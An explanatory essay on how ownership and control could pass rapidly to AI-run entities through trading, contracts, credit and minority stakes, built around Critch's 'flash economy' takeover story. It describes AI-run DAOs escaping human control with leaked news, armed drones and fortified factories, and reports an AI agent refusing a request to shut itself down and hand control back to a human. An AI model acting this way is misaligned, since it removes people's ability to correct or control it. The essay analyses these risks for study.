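# Fast transfer of ownership and control to AI-run entities while physical production lags

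## The flash economy story and what it says about ownership

A flash economy is an economy of AI-run organisations that forms, and escapes human control, within months. An AI-run organisation, or AI-run entity, is one in which AI systems make the decisions in practice, whoever legally owns it. The name "flash economy" comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), a set of short stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch is an AI safety researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, and the flash economy is the story in which deals and markets play the largest part.

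The flash economy story depends on two layers of an economy changing at different speeds. The physical layer of plants, machines, land, energy and goods changes slowly, since a mine or a power station takes years to build. The financial and legal layer consists of the records and rules that determine who owns what, who owes what and who may decide, such as shares, debts, contracts, votes and mandates. An entry in those records can change in seconds. If AI-run entities ever came to dominate an economy within a year or two, its ownership and control might therefore change hands long before its output changed noticeably.

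### Many powers, moving fast

Writers on AI risk commonly sort catastrophe stories by how many powers end up on top and by how fast AI improves. In a unipolar story, one AI system or organisation dominates. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Companies and governments have years to adapt to better AI in a slow take-off, but only weeks or months in a fast one.

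Critch wrote only about multipolar futures, some slow and some fast. The flash economy is one of the fast ones, along with a "flash war" in which two countries prepare automatic retaliation against each other and a malfunction sets it off. His subject was the "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends towards the same end whichever people or machines carry out the steps, and he asked readers not to dwell on the speed. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. In his economic stories, the process is competitive pressure to produce more and faster. Shutting down one company or AI system leaves that pressure in place, and another company takes the same step a little later.

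Critch describes no change of owner in the slow stories, which share the title "The Production Web"; AI-run entities acquire companies only in the fast version. In the slow stories, companies hand their management or engineering to software over several years, because those that hold back fall behind. In one version the automated companies abandon banks for digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail; in another the banks automate too. Human boards are still in place near the end, but they are overwhelmed and can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Courts offer no remedy, because competition law depends on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

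### DAOs and smart contracts

The entities in the fast version are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study for the British government of their legal status, describes them as organisations that coordinate people and resources through rules in computer code. The code typically runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central administrator and that nobody can in practice rewrite. The programs stored there, called smart contracts, follow conditional rules (if X occurs, carry out Y) and run without further human action. A smart contract might pass five per cent of every incoming payment to whoever arranged the sale. It need not be a contract in the legal sense, although two parties can use one to perform a contract they have made.

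In a typical DAO, smart contracts hold a treasury of digital tokens and set out how the organisation makes decisions, and holders of its governance tokens vote. The original ideal was that owners and decision-makers would be the same people, whereas a company separates its shareholders from the directors who run it. But the Law Commission found that most DAOs are neither fully autonomous nor fully decentralised, because humans vote on what happens next and the founding developers often keep a good deal of control. Many now use ordinary limited companies as well, partly because a US court held that the participants in one DAO formed an unincorporated association, which exposed them to liability for breaches of regulation. DAOs control billions of dollars of assets, and one lending platform with over 100,000 token holders has issued tokens for $2.5 billion of assets outside the blockchain.

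Critch's DAOs differ importantly from these because AI software finds and negotiates their deals. He leaves open who holds their tokens, and so whether anyone owns the DAOs. The Law Commission raised much the same problem about existing DAOs, noting that when one purports to hold assets, it is unclear who or what actually holds them. That uncertainty would matter a great deal if a DAO tried to buy a property company.

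### The story, day by day

Critch dates most of the events to a day or a month. Some are financial or legal (money, contracts, shares), some informational (software, research, news) and some physical.

| When | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin | Financial |
| Day 1 | To increase trade in GasCoin, CoinMart releases free software that bargains in ordinary language | Informational |
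| Days 1–60 | Developers use the software to build DAOs: five by day 30, dozens by day 60. The DAOs look for profitable partnerships, broker them by email and take a cut through smart contracts | Financial and legal |
| Within a DAO's first week of bargaining | Most DAOs make deals with human companies for computing resources, to experiment with better bargaining methods | Legal |
| By day 90 | Many DAOs can predict and deal with human institutions, including the stock market, and infer private information. Many start AI research of their own | Informational |
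| Days 90–100 | Anonymous news sites run by DAOs leak true facts about companies, which makes those companies readier to deal | Informational |
| Days 90–120 | The DAOs' research programs design most of the machines that will later run mines and factories | Informational |
| By day 150 | DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company | Legal |
| Days 120–180 | More DAOs copy the news-site method | Informational |
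| Within six months | DAOs contract with mining, construction, manufacturing and robotics companies, and building work starts on large, well-defended facilities | Legal, then physical |
| Months 6–12 | A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies | Financial and legal |
| Months 6–12 | The same DAO builds free solar-powered homes and robotic farms, with subsidies from other DAOs for the housing | Physical, with financial support |
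| Start of year two | A DAO brokers a deal with the leaders of all nuclear-armed countries to scrap their weapons. Lethal drones visit some of the leaders | Legal on its face, physical in its means |
| Year two | Three DAOs cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and divide the planet and the space above it between them | Physical, with an agreement among DAOs |

For most of the first five months, almost nothing new appears in the physical economy. The DAOs pay for computing resources and make deals with existing companies. By day 150 they are in business with almost every large firm in the world, but in Critch's account they have not yet opened a mine or a factory. The few people who notice include well-connected executives, who hear about it from other executives, and government agencies with surveillance powers.

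After that, physical production catches up quickly. About 100,000 carpenters, working with robots in teams of ten, finish 10,000 houses a day, and by the end of month 12 robots have raised the figure to 100,000. In year two, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. Even if every factory shut down after a single day, one factory would lead to nearly ten million ten days later (5^10 is about 9.8 million). At that pace it would hardly matter who had owned the old economy, because the new one would be far larger. Ownership matters in the months before the factories multiply. If real physical growth were slower than Critch imagines, that period would last longer and ownership would matter more.

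Ownership in the strict sense also plays a smaller part than a reader might expect from the coins and shares. Critch describes only one purchase of controlling shares, made by one DAO in one industry after construction has begun elsewhere. The DAOs get nearly everything else through contracts for brokerage, computing, mining, construction and machinery. A company that signs a contract takes on obligations but still runs itself. In the end, people can't stop the DAOs because their factories are everywhere, well defended and tied to basic needs. Before that point, the DAOs also use friendly news coverage, armed drones, and gifts of cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise press for regulation.

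Critch takes no position on how fast the events in the story could happen in reality. A reviewer of the essay objected that in nearly all of his scenarios, much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The objection is strongest for day 150, when almost every major company has signed, because thousands of legal departments would have had to move as fast as the software soliciting them.

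The early stage of deals and share purchases is also easy to lose in retelling. A 2021 summary of seven AI takeover scenarios, written for the same community of researchers, reduces the flash economy to production. Several AI systems each come to handle a large fraction of one industry's output, people enjoy free housing and food, whole countries grow dependent, and by the second year the systems' facilities are too well defended for human opposition to succeed. The summary describes the ending fairly but omits GasCoin, the brokered contracts and the controlling shares. Someone who knew only this version would think the flash economy was a story about very fast growth in output, and would have no reason to ask who owned or controlled anything on day 150.

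### One factory, four people

In everyday use, "owning" a business covers several things that different people can hold separately. For example, a factory might belong to a company while four people each have some claim to it or control over it.

The first is a shareholder with 60 per cent of the company's shares. The shares carry a claim, which is a legal right to money or goods, in this case part of any profit the company pays out. They also carry votes to elect the board. These votes are a control right, which is a right to decide how people use an asset or run an organisation. A lender also has a claim, to repayment with interest, but has no vote and no say while the company keeps paying. If the company stops paying, the loan agreement may allow the lender to take over the factory or force a sale, which turns the claim into control. The manager has a control right under a mandate from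 the board, but no claim beyond a salary. The guard at the gate has the keys, and therefore physical possession, but no claim or control right.

Each of these positions can change while the rest stay the same. The shareholder can sell to an AI-run fund, and once the trade reaches settlement (when it becomes final and the shares and money are exchanged), the company has a new majority owner while the plant runs as before. The board can replace the manager with an AI system. This is delegation, in which the power to decide passes to someone or something else but ownership does not change. The lender can sell the loan to a stranger. The guard can change the locks and keep everyone out, and then controls the factory even though no register records a change.

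The guard's case shows that ownership records depend on enforcement. Shareholders can vote for a board, and the board can dismiss a guard. If the guard will not leave, the company can ask a court for an order, which the police then carry out. As long as each of these steps works, a change in the records is enough to change who directs the machines. If the police refuse to come or cannot get in, the owners on record have a legal claim they cannot enforce.

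In Critch's story, a DAO's cut of a brokered deal is a claim, and the shares in the real estate companies are both claims and control rights. The news sites give the DAOs influence over people who hold rights, but confer no rights themselves. The DAOs gain possession last, with the fortified factories, and only possession would still be worth something to them if every court in the world ruled against them.

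### Three kinds of AI-run entity

In April 2026 Andon Market, a shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, opened in San Francisco. Its website calls it the city's first "AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner". But according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the shop's owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, whose formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment. Legally, Luna has a mandate, like the manager of the factory, and the owners keep the claims.

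Andon Market is thus a human-owned company that an AI manages. The arrangement already partly works. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed the applicants, but it also made mistakes with work schedules and placed large orders that nobody needed. Critch's 2021 story featured fictional software that approaches strangers and negotiates deals with them. Five years later, such software was hiring shop staff. Whether owners can always take back the authority they give an AI is a separate question. Lichtenberg describes a live trial before a business conference in which a journalist asked another of the company's agents to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The agent refused. The journalist was one of about 25 colleagues testing the agent and did not own it, so the refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to the same order from its owners.

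By contrast, when an entity has no human owner, nobody holds the shares, or there are no shares, and the organisation keeps whatever it earns. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" of this sort, which had not become law as of September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, explains that AI agents or robots would run such a corporation, that it could sign contracts and hold assets, and that human shareholders would be optional. Even its most autonomous form would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the corporation's obligations at formation. Creditors could therefore still have a human to pursue even if the corporation had no owner.

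In the remaining case an AI itself holds title, so the land or share register names the AI system rather than a company. Press reports often seem to describe this case when the actual proposal is milder. In Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered, a draft law would create a type of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) presents it as the AI agent's own legal entity, able to sign contracts, own property and answer lawsuits. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that AI agents could serve as the legally recognised managers of such companies under state supervision, and that nobody had introduced the draft in the state's General Assembly by mid-November 2026. In both accounts the company would own the property and the AI would run the company. The Argentine bill has caused similar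 confusion. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026), a news agency report, says the bill would grant legal personality to AI, which would come close to letting an AI hold title, while in Stanciuc's account a corporation would hold the contracts and the assets.

In practice, these arrangements differ in who could lawfully undo them. The owners of a human-owned company can vote to dismiss an AI manager. An entity without owners has nobody to hold that vote, so any correction has to come from a court, a regulator, an unpaid creditor or any human representative the law requires. If an AI held title in its own name, it would keep its property even if every company it managed were dissolved.

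In Critch's slow stories, humans own the companies and AI manages them. It is puzzling how shareholders could lose out to systems that supposedly work for them, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, challenged Critch on this point. It is less clear who owns the DAOs in the flash economy. If the developers or token holders could claim the profits and switch the software off, the DAOs would be human-owned, and the flash economy would look more like a few programmers becoming extraordinarily rich, at least until they lost control of the software. If nobody could do these things, the DAOs would have no owners, and their purchase of the real estate companies would give a large part of the world's property to organisations that are accountable to no one.

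### A weak thesis and a strong one

The story can support a weak thesis and a much stronger one. The weak thesis is that ownership and control of a large part of an economy can pass to AI-run entities well before its output changes much. The strong thesis is that this transfer is the main way humans lose power, so disempowerment (humanity as a whole losing the ability to decide its future, or to take that ability back) happens mainly through finance and law. Critch was writing about competitive pressure and did not set out to defend either thesis.

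The weak thesis is about speed and scale. It holds only if trades settle quickly, AI-run entities find the money to buy companies or persuade owners to delegate control to them, and the law recognises the result. Ordinary obstacles would count against it, such as a registrar who refuses to enter a DAO as a shareholder or a competition authority that takes a year to approve a takeover.

The strong thesis requires all of that and more. It would be supported by a case in which people were still physically able to take back control but did not, because the contracts were valid, the shares had been paid for, and no court or parliament was willing to set them aside. Suppose instead that AI-run entities held most of the shares in a country's companies, and its parliament voted to cancel them. If managers, guards and police complied, ownership would have changed hands twice, but humans would have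 kept their power throughout. If nobody dared to carry out the vote, because hospitals and farms could no longer run without the AI systems or because armed drones stood at the factory gates, humans would have lost power through dependence or force, with ownership playing only a secondary part.

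## Why claims can change hands faster than output can change

Ownership and control can run ahead of output through four ordinary channels, some of which take seconds and others months.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Money, and shares from a willing seller | Shares and their votes | Milliseconds to agree; one or two business days to become final |
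| Repricing | New expectations about future profits | More wealth for whoever already holds the shares | Seconds to hours |
| Contracts for future goods | A promise to pay | A claim on goods or capacity that may not exist yet | Often weeks or months to negotiate; years to deliver |
| Credit | Security, and a promise to repay | Money to spend now, or control for the lender after a default | Minutes to months |

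### Trading and settlement

A share trade takes place in stages. An exchange's computers match a buy order with a sell order, which fixes the price and quantity. Software already places most orders on major exchanges and reacts within milliseconds, according to *The Millisecond Meridian* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer. A clearing house then becomes the counterparty to both sides and offsets each broker's purchases against its sales, so the broker delivers only the difference. In the last stage, settlement, a central depository moves the shares from the seller's broker to the buyer's broker, and the money goes the other way. Until settlement, the buyer has a contract for the shares but does not own them.

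Settling a trade has taken one business day in the US since May 2024. It still takes two in the EU, which plans to move to one in October 2027. Computers could do the work faster, but the delay gives brokers time to offset trades, find cash and correct mistakes.

The systems that record ownership can already handle enormous volumes, so they would not hold up a buyer with enough money. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which runs the main depository for US securities, reports that its subsidiaries processed $4.7 quadrillion of transactions in 2025, about 41 times the $114 trillion of securities in the depository (DTCC, 2026). Much of that total was the same government bonds moving back and forth as collateral for short-term loans, so it is a poor measure of how often companies change owners.

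Tokenisation could cut settlement to seconds. A tokenised share is an entry on a blockchain that represents a share held by the depository. A program can exchange it for digital money in a single operation, so either both sides of the trade go through or neither does. On 15 July 2026, DTCC and about 40 firms tested tokenisation with real securities. DTCC's *Live Production Trades*, an hour-by-hour log, records that J.P. Morgan turned holdings in a large stock fund into tokens at about 9 a.m. By 10:45 the bank had used tokenised assets as collateral for its positions at CME, a derivatives exchange, and by 1 p.m. other firms had bought and sold tokenised shares and government bonds. The tokens carry the same ownership rights as ordinary securities, and holders can convert them back.

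DTCC's tokenisation service opened to customers on a small scale in October 2026. Global Custodian's *DTCC launches tokenisation service for DTC-custodied securities* reports 20 participants, including Citi, JP Morgan and State Street, and two networks, one private to DTCC. DTCC (2026) had earlier announced that the link to Stellar, a public blockchain, would come in the first half of 2027.

Five US exchanges began trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). An AI-run fund can now buy American shares on an exchange at three in the morning, although the longer hours do not make trades settle sooner.

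Fast settlement also requires fast payment, which stablecoins can provide. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Holders can send it at any hour, and payments usually become final within seconds or minutes. Circle, which issues one of the largest stablecoins, took part in the July trades. But a stablecoin can pay for a share in one step only if the share is also a token on a connected network. At the end of 2026, most US share trades still settled in the ordinary way.

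Faster settlement saves someone buying a company only about a day. It matters more to a fund that trades constantly, because the fund can reuse the same money within seconds.

The usual obstacle for a buyer is a shortage of willing sellers. Suppose 0.5 per cent of a company's shares trade on a typical day, and a fund can buy a fifth of those without driving up the price. The fund gains 0.1 per cent of the company a day and needs 500 trading days, about two years, to reach half. It could instead offer every shareholder a higher price, which is quicker but triggers the waiting periods in takeover law. A founder or family that holds most of the votes can refuse to sell. Votes can also arrive later than shares, because only those who hold shares on a record date set before each shareholder meeting may vote at it.

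Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks and brokers have to establish who their customers are, and usually which people own or control a corporate customer. DTCC's tokens do not avoid these checks, since they go to wallets that its participants choose, and the participants are regulated firms. An AI-run entity would therefore need at least one such firm to act for it. It could hold stablecoins without opening an account, but the largest issuers can freeze them.

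### Repricing

A share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn in future, so it can change as soon as their expectations do. A standard formula, the Gordon growth model, gives

price = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the yearly rate at which they expect the dividend to grow. The formula adds up all future dividends after reducing each one to allow for the wait. Next year's dividend counts as D/(1 + r), the following year's as D(1 + g)/(1 + r)², and so on. As long as g is smaller than r, this endless series adds up to D/(r − g).

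Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $3 a share next year and investors require a return of 8 per cent. If they expect dividends to grow by 2 per cent a year, the share price is 3/0.06, or $50. If a new AI system leads them to expect growth of 5 per cent, the price doubles at once to 3/0.03, or $100, although next year's dividend is still $3 and the company has produced nothing extra. The first ten years' dividends are worth about $22 today at the lower growth rate and $25 at the higher one, so about $47 of the $50 rise comes from dividends more than ten years away.

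If a share price rises from $50 to $100, someone who bought at $50 gains $50 a share, and whoever sold to them misses that gain. An AI-run fund that foresaw such changes slightly earlier than other investors could grow rich without running a business, much as one of Critch's DAOs does on the stock market before it buys real estate companies. But a price change alone does not change who controls a company. A fund with 10 per cent of the votes still has 10 per cent after the price doubles. It can now buy more of other assets whose prices have not risen, but if every company's price doubled at once, it could not buy a larger stake in any of them than before.

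The stock market debut of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, shows how quickly prices can move, although humans run the company, so this was not a transfer to an AI-run entity. Investors in its public offering of November 2026 paid $83 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By 2:20 p.m. they were at about $95, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97. The fall from the peak to $95 took roughly $350 billion off the company's value in a few hours, while its computers and customers stayed much the same.

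A fund can profit from repricing only on shares that it buys before other investors believe the forecast. After that, nobody will sell at $50, and even before then the fund's own purchases tend to push up the price. A higher required return can also cancel the gain. If r rises from 8 to 11 per cent while expected growth rises from 2 to 5, the price stays at $50. An AI boom could plausibly raise r, because companies building data centres and power plants would compete for the same savings and drive up interest rates.

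### Contracts for things not yet built

A contract can create a claim on goods that nobody has made yet. In a supply agreement, a customer promises to buy future output, sometimes for many years. A lease gives the right to use a building or machine for a fixed period, and the parties can sign it before construction starts. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price.

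Some of these contracts also confer control. Suppose a customer has bought a mine's whole output for the next ten years, and the agreement sets the quantity and grade of the ore. The owner keeps the mine but gives up much of its control over what the mine produces. An AI-run entity could use such contracts to direct a good deal of future production without owning the facilities.

Anthropic's computing commitments show how far promised spending can exceed the physical capacity built so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895.4 billion of committed spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At the latest quarter's revenue of $17 billion, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

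EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion and gave a timetable. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times the latest quarter's revenue. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the agreements may require it to pay for capacity it does not use. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario so that it can still pay if demand is lower than hoped.

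Much of the computing capacity under contract does not exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, which the landlord will deliver across 2027 and 2028. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports an April 2026 deal under which Broadcom will supply about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity based on Google's chips from 2027 through 2031. It also describes a contract that provides for future changes in ownership, in which Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic's shares, $5 billion of it immediately and the rest subject to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

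Some of these promises are more binding than others. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier version of the filing, describes at least $518 billion of spending over a decade, largely under deals that Anthropic cannot cancel. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the later total depends on contractual conditions or carries termination rights. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through May 2029, though either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. If the agreement runs to term, the payments will total about $45 billion, but Anthropic is committed to paying less than $4 billion at any time.

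Delivery is the slowest part of any such contract. A customer that leases 401 megawatts of capacity can't run software on it until someone has finished the site and connected it to power, and if the builder fails, the customer may have only a right to sue. The customer's promise to pay also has to be credible. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and its revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year. A DAO a few weeks old would have no comparable finances to show a supplier.

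In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the DAOs start out as brokers, a business that takes little capital. They are paid a cut of the profits from the deals they broker, so they receive the money only as the companies earn it. To buy a company sooner, a DAO would have to sell its future cuts to an investor or borrow against them.

### Credit

Credit turns expected income into money that a buyer can spend now. Suppose an AI-run fund has $20 million and borrows $80 million to buy a company worth $100 million. The fund gets all the votes while putting up a fifth of the price. If the company's value rises to $125 million, the fund's stake net of debt grows from $20 million to $45 million, and the fund can borrow more against it. If the value falls to $80 million, that stake is worth nothing.

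How quickly a borrower gets money depends mostly on the security it can offer. A broker can lend almost at once against shares already in a client's account, and lending programs on blockchains do the same with digital tokens, without a human decision on each loan. Those programs generally require security worth more than the loan, so they are little use to a newcomer with no assets. A loan to buy a whole company usually takes weeks or months, because lenders want to examine the company's accounts, negotiate terms and find others to share the risk.

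Lenders will provide large sums to borrowers they trust. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone sought roughly $36 billion of debt for a new company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors later put the new company's debt at about $35 billion and reported that Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of it. Anthropic can therefore use the chips without buying them, and the lenders can seek repayment from Broadcom, an established chip company, if the payments stop. An AI-run entity with no history would probably need a guarantor too, and few companies would risk their own money for a borrower they don't know.

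A default can give the lender control, as in the factory example, sometimes through shares that the borrower has pledged as security. An AI-run entity could seek this outcome by buying a struggling company's debts at a discount and exchanging them for ownership after a default, a strategy that investors call "loan to own". This avoids one of the main obstacles to buying shares, because the existing shareholders don't have to be willing to sell.

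Debt can also force owners to sell. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to raise cash when bond prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further. Fair Observer presents this as a case of automated strategies reacting faster than the institutions meant to keep the market stable. Slow human decisions made the fall worse, however, because some funds had to wait for money from many separate pension schemes. The Bank of England halted the fall by buying bonds. In a crisis like this, a buyer with ready cash can buy assets that their owners would normally keep.

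Companies that rent out AI computing have taken on a similar risk. Blodget (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that CoreWeave and its competitors borrowed tens of billions of dollars, assuming demand would keep growing very fast. By October 2026 interest rates were rising, Anthropic's growth appeared to be slowing, and these companies' share prices were collapsing. If one of them defaulted, its creditors might end up owning its data centres.

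Gaining control of a company through its debt would take far longer than a share trade. A lender can sometimes sell pledged shares within days or weeks, but a US company can file for bankruptcy, which freezes most attempts to collect. The court may then need months or years to settle who gets the company, and the existing managers usually keep running it in the meantime.

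## How fast AI-run entities could gain a controlling share

Suppose AI-run entities hold a share s of all wealth and everyone else holds the remaining 1 − s. If AI-run wealth grows at a rate gA a year and everyone else's at gH, the ratio between the two after t years is

s/(1 − s) at the start × e^((gA − gH)t)

where e is about 2.718 and growth compounds continuously. Only the difference between the two rates matters. If both sides double their wealth every year, the AI-run share stays where it was.

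AI-run entities with a 1 per cent share own $1 for every $99 that others own. To reach 50 per cent they need $1 for every $1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold. This requires (gA − gH)t to equal ln 99, or about 4.6. It takes 46 years if their wealth grows ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and about nine years if it grows 50 points faster. To reach 50 per cent in one year, their wealth would have to grow 99-fold relative to everyone else's.

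If the wealth of AI-run entities grew tenfold a year relative to everyone else's, their share would rise from 1 per cent to half in two years. Starting from a hundredth of 1 per cent would take twice as long, because their wealth would have to grow 9,999-fold relative to everyone else's, rather than 99-fold. A few DAOs in their first weeks would start with far less. Anthropic's revenue recently grew slightly faster than tenfold a year, but revenue is not wealth, and a company can grow that fast only while it is a small part of the economy that supplies its customers and electricity.

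A gap might also never open. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. People might then become enormously richer while each person's share of total wealth stayed fixed. Differences in spending could still open a gap. If AI-run entities reinvested everything and people spent 3 per cent of their wealth each year, the entities' wealth would grow three percentage points a year faster, and their share of the total would take about 150 years to rise from 1 per cent to half.

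The formula covers only growth. When the board of a human-owned company hands management to an AI, the company and all its assets become AI-run at once, without anyone having to earn a higher return.

### The limits of trading

Trading looks like the quickest way to earn an exceptional return, but it mostly moves wealth from one investor to another. All investors together earn the market return, so if AI-run funds beat the market, other investors as a group must trail it. If funds with a share s of the market beat it by d percentage points a year, the others trail it by d × s/(1 − s) points on average. With 1 per cent of the market, funds that beat it by 50 points a year would cost other investors about half a point a year, which few people would notice. The loss would be 12.5 points a year if the funds held 20 per cent of the market, and 33 points if they held 40 per cent.

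Investors who lose that much can stop trading. Someone who buys and holds an index fund, which owns shares in many companies, earns roughly the market return however well others trade. The losses would fall on active traders, who would eventually give up or run out of money. Market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell throughout the day, would probably react sooner. When they keep losing to better-informed customers, they widen the gap between their buying and selling prices or stop making offers. AI-run funds could keep trading with each other, but that would not increase their combined share.

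Large orders also move prices against the trader. An investor who wants a lot of shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders, and the price tends to rise as the buying goes on. The standard estimate of the rise is the square-root law:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here I is the rise in price by the end of the purchase, Q is the amount bought, V is the amount the whole market trades in a day, σ is the share's daily volatility (the size of a typical daily price change) and Y is a number near 1. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, report that the law holds across asset types, trading venues and periods, although researchers still disagree about why. Buying more slowly makes little difference to the price rise. An investor whose orders make up 0.1 per cent of trading raises the price about as much as one who buys the same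 total ten times faster.

The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), which used eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They estimated the power of Q separately in 2,299 datasets for individual shares, rather than assuming a square root. The average power was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected for a small statistical bias, and Y averaged 0.84. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) put Y for Apple shares at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction, so the shape of the law is better established than the size of the effect.

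Suppose a fund buys $40 million of a share that has a daily volatility of 2 per cent and $400 million of trading a day. With Y at 0.84, the price rises by 0.84 × 2% × √0.1, or about 0.53 per cent. The price follows the same square-root curve while the fund is buying, so the average price the fund pays is above the starting price by two-thirds of the full rise, or about 0.35 per cent, which adds about $140,000 to the cost.

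That is small next to $40 million, but it limits how much a fund can earn from a good forecast. Suppose the fund knows that the share price will soon rise by 0.5 per cent. It should stop buying at about $35 million, because by then its own purchases have raised the price by 0.5 per cent. Its profit is about $59,000 before the cost of selling the shares, and a fund with $10 billion could make no more from the same forecast.

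If the fund correctly forecasts a rise twice as large, it can buy four times as much and make eight times the profit, provided the square-root law still holds for an order of that size. An AI that foresaw large price changes could therefore grow very quickly while it was small, but its rate of return would fall once it had more money than it could invest using its forecasts.

The law is little help in pricing a takeover. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, researchers typically observe it for orders of up to about a tenth of a day's trading, and a majority stake in a large company can equal 150 days' trading.

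### Dilution by newcomers

AI-run entities could avoid these limits by creating new wealth. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in an online essay that human owners would in this way lose their share of a fast-growing economy, even if they began with all of it and the change was entirely peaceful. New companies keep some of the value they create. If 1 per cent of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners hold 0.99^n of the total after n rounds. Their share falls to half after about 69 rounds.

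Millidge says that faster growth shortens each round but does not say how long a round lasts. Millidge compares the AI transition to the decline of the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance over 100 to 200 years of industrialisation, and expects it to take "many decades or even centuries", depending partly on shortages of computing power and energy and on how long infrastructure takes to build. For 69 rounds to fit into one year, each would have to last about five days. AI-run companies might sign contracts that quickly, but in each round they would also have to create something of value, collect the proceeds and reinvest them.

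The result depends heavily on what the 1 per cent is a share of. The formula 0.99^n applies only if newcomers take 1 per cent of all the original owners' wealth in every round. If newcomers instead take a fraction L of the growth in that wealth, and keep everything their own wealth earns, the original owners' share is G^(−L) once total wealth has multiplied G times. With L at 1 per cent, their share falls to half only after total wealth has grown 2^100-fold, a 31-digit number, so a transfer of that size would never matter in practice.

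Millidge thinks the leak is actually far larger, and that incumbents probably capture less than half of new value even today. If L is 50 per cent, the original owners' share halves once total wealth has quadrupled. That could happen within a lifetime at ordinary growth rates, but a fast transfer would require it within a year or two. Rising share prices could quadruple wealth on paper without any increase in output, but most of that gain would go to existing shareholders and little to newcomers. Some of the newcomers would also be human-run companies, as nearly all of them have been so far.

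### Control with a minority stake

AI-run entities would need much less wealth to control companies than to own most of the economy. A majority of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting is normally enough to choose the board, and many shareholders do not vote. Suppose a fund holds 30 per cent of a company and the holders of only half the other shares vote. For every 100 shares, 65 votes are then cast, and the fund needs just three of the other 35 to win.

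Activist funds can influence companies with far smaller stakes by persuading other shareholders to vote with them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02 per cent of the shares, because large institutional investors supported its candidates. An AI-run fund that made a good case might do the same, but its influence would depend on investors who could vote against its candidates at the next election.

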